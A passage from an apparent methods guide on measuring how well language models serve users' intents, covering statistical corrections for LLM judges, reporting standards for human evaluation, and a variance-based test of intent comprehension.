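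Asking the model to rate topicality and trustworthiness before giving an overall score raised kappa by an average of 0.21, which is a good reason to score items separately. Telling the model more about what the searcher wanted helped much less. A description of the topic added 0.01, and a note on what should count as relevant added 0.06. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the model's background knowledge may have made these details unnecessary, especially on public data. A card should help more for the fund, because the model's background knowledge won't include the partners' page limit, but the small gains here are a reason to test whether it does.

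Even the best available judge makes errors. To estimate them, the researcher needs a second sample of users' verdicts, because the judge will seem more accurate than it is on the labels used to choose it. The judge's behaviour can also change over time, so Bing has trained assessors relabel a sample every week.

Prediction-powered inference can use the second sample to correct the scores without estimating Se or Sp. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains the method in simple terms. The researcher measures how much the judge overrates outputs in the sample, then subtracts that from the judge's pass rate on all the others. If the judge passes 75% of the sample and users pass 61%, the judge's rate is 14 points too high, so a pass rate of 74% on the remaining outputs becomes 60%.

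A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge:

estimate = u + λ(o − o_s)

Here u is the users' pass rate in the sample, o_s is the judge's pass rate in the same sample, and o is the judge's pass rate on the remaining outputs. Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. Researchers choose the value of λ that gives the most precise estimate, so a poor judge gets little weight.

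The variance formula in the paper shows how much a judge improves the precision of the estimate. Suppose 200 outputs have users' verdicts, another 1,000 have only the judge's, and the true rate is 0.60. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, adding the judge makes the estimate about as precise as 340 users' verdicts would. With a more lenient judge, whose specificity is 0.5, the equivalent is only 240, so the judge adds about as much precision as 40 more users' verdicts.

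Chen and colleagues prove that the basic method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, but it needs a sample that represents the outputs being scored. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that it becomes biased if the share of good outputs in the sample differs from the share in the outputs being scored, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid as long as the judge's error rates don't change. In an experiment on prompts, the researcher can get a representative sample by picking outputs from each format at random and asking the users to mark them, so PPI++ is usually the better choice. Its estimates can still be far off when the judge is very bad. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ ranked the two models correctly but estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, with an interval that excluded the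 true value.

Lee and colleagues also asked when a fixed number of human labels is better used to correct a judge than simply averaged. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected (Rogan–Gladen) estimate can be more precise than the average only if both exceed about 0.85. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, met the condition for that data. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

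To get a 95% interval narrower than 0.1 for format A in the worked example, the paper's formula requires nearly 400 labels, half on outputs that fit and half on outputs that don't. Format B would need about as many again. In one of the paper's own examples, about 200 labels are enough because the interval stops at zero and has only one side. The judge in that example has a specificity of 0.7 and passes 30% of outputs, as it would if no output were good.

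### How researchers report human evaluations

All of these corrections treat human verdicts as the truth, so readers need to know how people reached them. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked how often researchers report this. They read 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long texts written by models. For each paper, they recorded which of 20 details it reported, such as the number of annotators, their instructions and how the researchers handled disagreements. They counted a detail as reported even if the paper mentioned it only briefly.

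The median paper reported 7 of the 20. Nearly all named the qualities people judged, but only about half included the instructions or explained the choice of qualities. About 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals, and none had calculated in advance how many outputs it needed. The median sample was 170 outputs. Even with perfect marking, that many per format would give a researcher only about an even chance of detecting the difference between true rates of 0.70 and 0.60.

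A missing detail doesn't prove that a study was badly run, and some of the 20 details don't apply to every study. Mei and colleagues expect most papers to report 15 or 16 of them. They give the annotators' kappa on yes-or-no questions as 0.51 in one place and 0.54 in another, but this hardly affects the overall result.

Researchers increasingly use human evaluations to check LLM judges, but Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among the papers that did so. If a paper doesn't report what its annotators knew about the request, readers can't tell whether a judge's high agreement with them reflects users' intents at all.

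### Doing without a reference

Given the cost of cards and users' verdicts, some researchers have looked for a test that needs neither. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, start from the idea that a model that understands a request should give similar answers when the wording changes and different answers when the intent does. They divide the variance of a model's answers into three parts:

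Var(v) = Var(E[v | I]) + E[Var(E[v | I, P] | I)] + E[Var(v | I, P)]

Here v is a numerical answer, I is the intent and P is the wording. The first part comes from changes of intent, the second from changes of wording within the same intent, and the third from differences between repeated answers to the same prompt.

For example, suppose a model answers two requests, each worded in two ways. Its average answers are 10 and 14 for the two wordings of the first request, and 30 and 34 for the second. The averages for the two requests are 12 and 32, so intent contributes a variance of 100. Each wording's average is 2 away from its request's average, so wording contributes 4. If repeated answers to the same prompt have a variance of 16, the total variance is 120, of which 83% comes from intent, 3% from wording and 13% from repetition.

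Kunievsky and Evans used estimation questions in five areas, including transport, personal finance and health. Judging from the number of answers they report, there were about 24 questions in each area. Each question had 12 versions with different details, such as a different income in a tax question, and each version served as a separate intent. To vary the wording, they had GPT-4.1 translate each question through a chain of languages and back into English, which gave ten paraphrases. Five models from the Llama and Gemma families then answered every combination of intent and paraphrase up to 25 times, for a total of about 1.77 million answers.

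Intent accounted for about 20% of the variance in the two smallest models and about 50% in the three larger ones. Wording also had more effect on the larger models. When Gemma 3 27B estimated how many hours a month a city department spends coordinating events, 69% of the variance came from the paraphrase. Some of the paraphrases may have changed the question slightly. Two people checked 200 of them, and one judged that 95% kept the original intent, the other 91%. Between them they rejected 25, but only three were rejected by both. All five models received the same paraphrases, so any changes in meaning should affect the comparison between models less than the percentages themselves.

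A model can do well on this test and still be wrong. Kunievsky and Evans give the example of a model trained only on economic data from 2020. Asked about 2023 in several ways, it may give the same outdated answer every time. The test can also miss much larger errors. If the model in the small example doubled all its answers, every variance would be four times as large, but the percentages would stay the same. Kunievsky and Evans intend the measure to complement accuracy tests, not replace them.

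The method also can't detect what a user left out. It assigns one intent to each prompt, and in the experiment every difference in intent appears in the text. The manager and a student who both type "analyse the online education market" would count as having the same intent. A model that answered every paraphrase of that prompt with an overview for students would look perfectly consistent, even though the manager couldn't use the overview.

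The test is more useful for finding problems before a researcher recruits any users. If paraphrases of one question lead to estimates of 40 and 100 hours, the researcher can tell without a card that at least one estimate is wrong.
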